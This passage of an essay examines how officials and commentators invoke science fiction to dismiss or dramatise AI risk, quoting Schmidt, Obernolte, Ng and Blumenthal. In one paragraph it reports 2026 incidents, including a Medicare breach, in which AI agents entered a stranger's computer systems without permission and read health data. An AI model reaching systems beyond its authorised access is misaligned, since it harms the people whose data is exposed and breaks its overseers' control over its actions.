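Comparisons with fiction are risky for anyone who wants officials to listen, because opponents can use them to make a serious idea sound childish. On 24 March 1983, the day after Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, Senator Edward Kennedy attacked his "reckless Star Wars schemes". People have also used comparisons with fiction to dismiss warnings about AI.

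At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 17 April 2018, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who was advising the Pentagon, complained that people always wanted to discuss "movie-inspired death scenarios". He predicted they were one to two decades away and suggested worrying about them later. In March 2023 Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a degree in AI, told *The New York Times* that he often had to explain to colleagues that the main dangers would not come from evil robots with lasers in their eyes. In June 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the *Financial Times* that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would create huge liabilities for "science-fiction risks".

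Schmidt made a claim about timing that people can check later. Obernolte argued that Congress was looking at the wrong danger, and he supported regulating AI in other ways. Ng's phrase alone gives no reason to think the risks are small. Making a film about a danger does not make it less likely. *WarGames* got many things wrong, but its writers were right that outsiders could reach important computers by telephone.

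The dismissal contains a fair point. People tend to overestimate the chance of things they can easily picture, and Vicsek and Pinter's students could picture an AI catastrophe much more easily than an AI success. An official may reasonably ask whether a witness has evidence for a danger or only a vivid description of it. But the official can ask that without mentioning films, and the witness can answer it.

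People also use the comparison to make warnings sound more urgent. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal said that AI's capabilities were "no longer fantasies of science fiction". Such a phrase can exaggerate a danger as easily as Ng's can play it down. If a minister said after the Medicare breach that science fiction had become reality, listeners might imagine the whole plot of a film, although the agent had read health statistics and file names.

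Since the incidents of 2026, nobody can call it science fiction that an AI agent might enter a stranger's computer system without permission, because the developers have admitted that it happened. But no AI system escaped everyone's control in those incidents, so officials can still call warnings of human extinction science fiction without contradicting the record. Obernolte's remark also holds up, because agents that fill in police forms and search government websites look nothing like robots with lasers.

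Nobody appears to have counted how often officials used the phrase before and after the summer of 2026. Researchers could do this using hearing transcripts, if they separated dismissals like Ng's from warnings like Blumenthal's. In Australia, at least, Marles and Kwon played down the Medicare breach without suggesting that such a thing could not happen.

An official who calls a danger science fiction also risks losing trust if it later happens. The public will then have reason to doubt his ability to judge the next danger, and perhaps his honesty if he had seen evidence of the first. Schmidt expressed doubt in a way that is safer for public trust. He gave a date, so people could check his judgement, and anyone who disagreed could argue about the date instead of the films.
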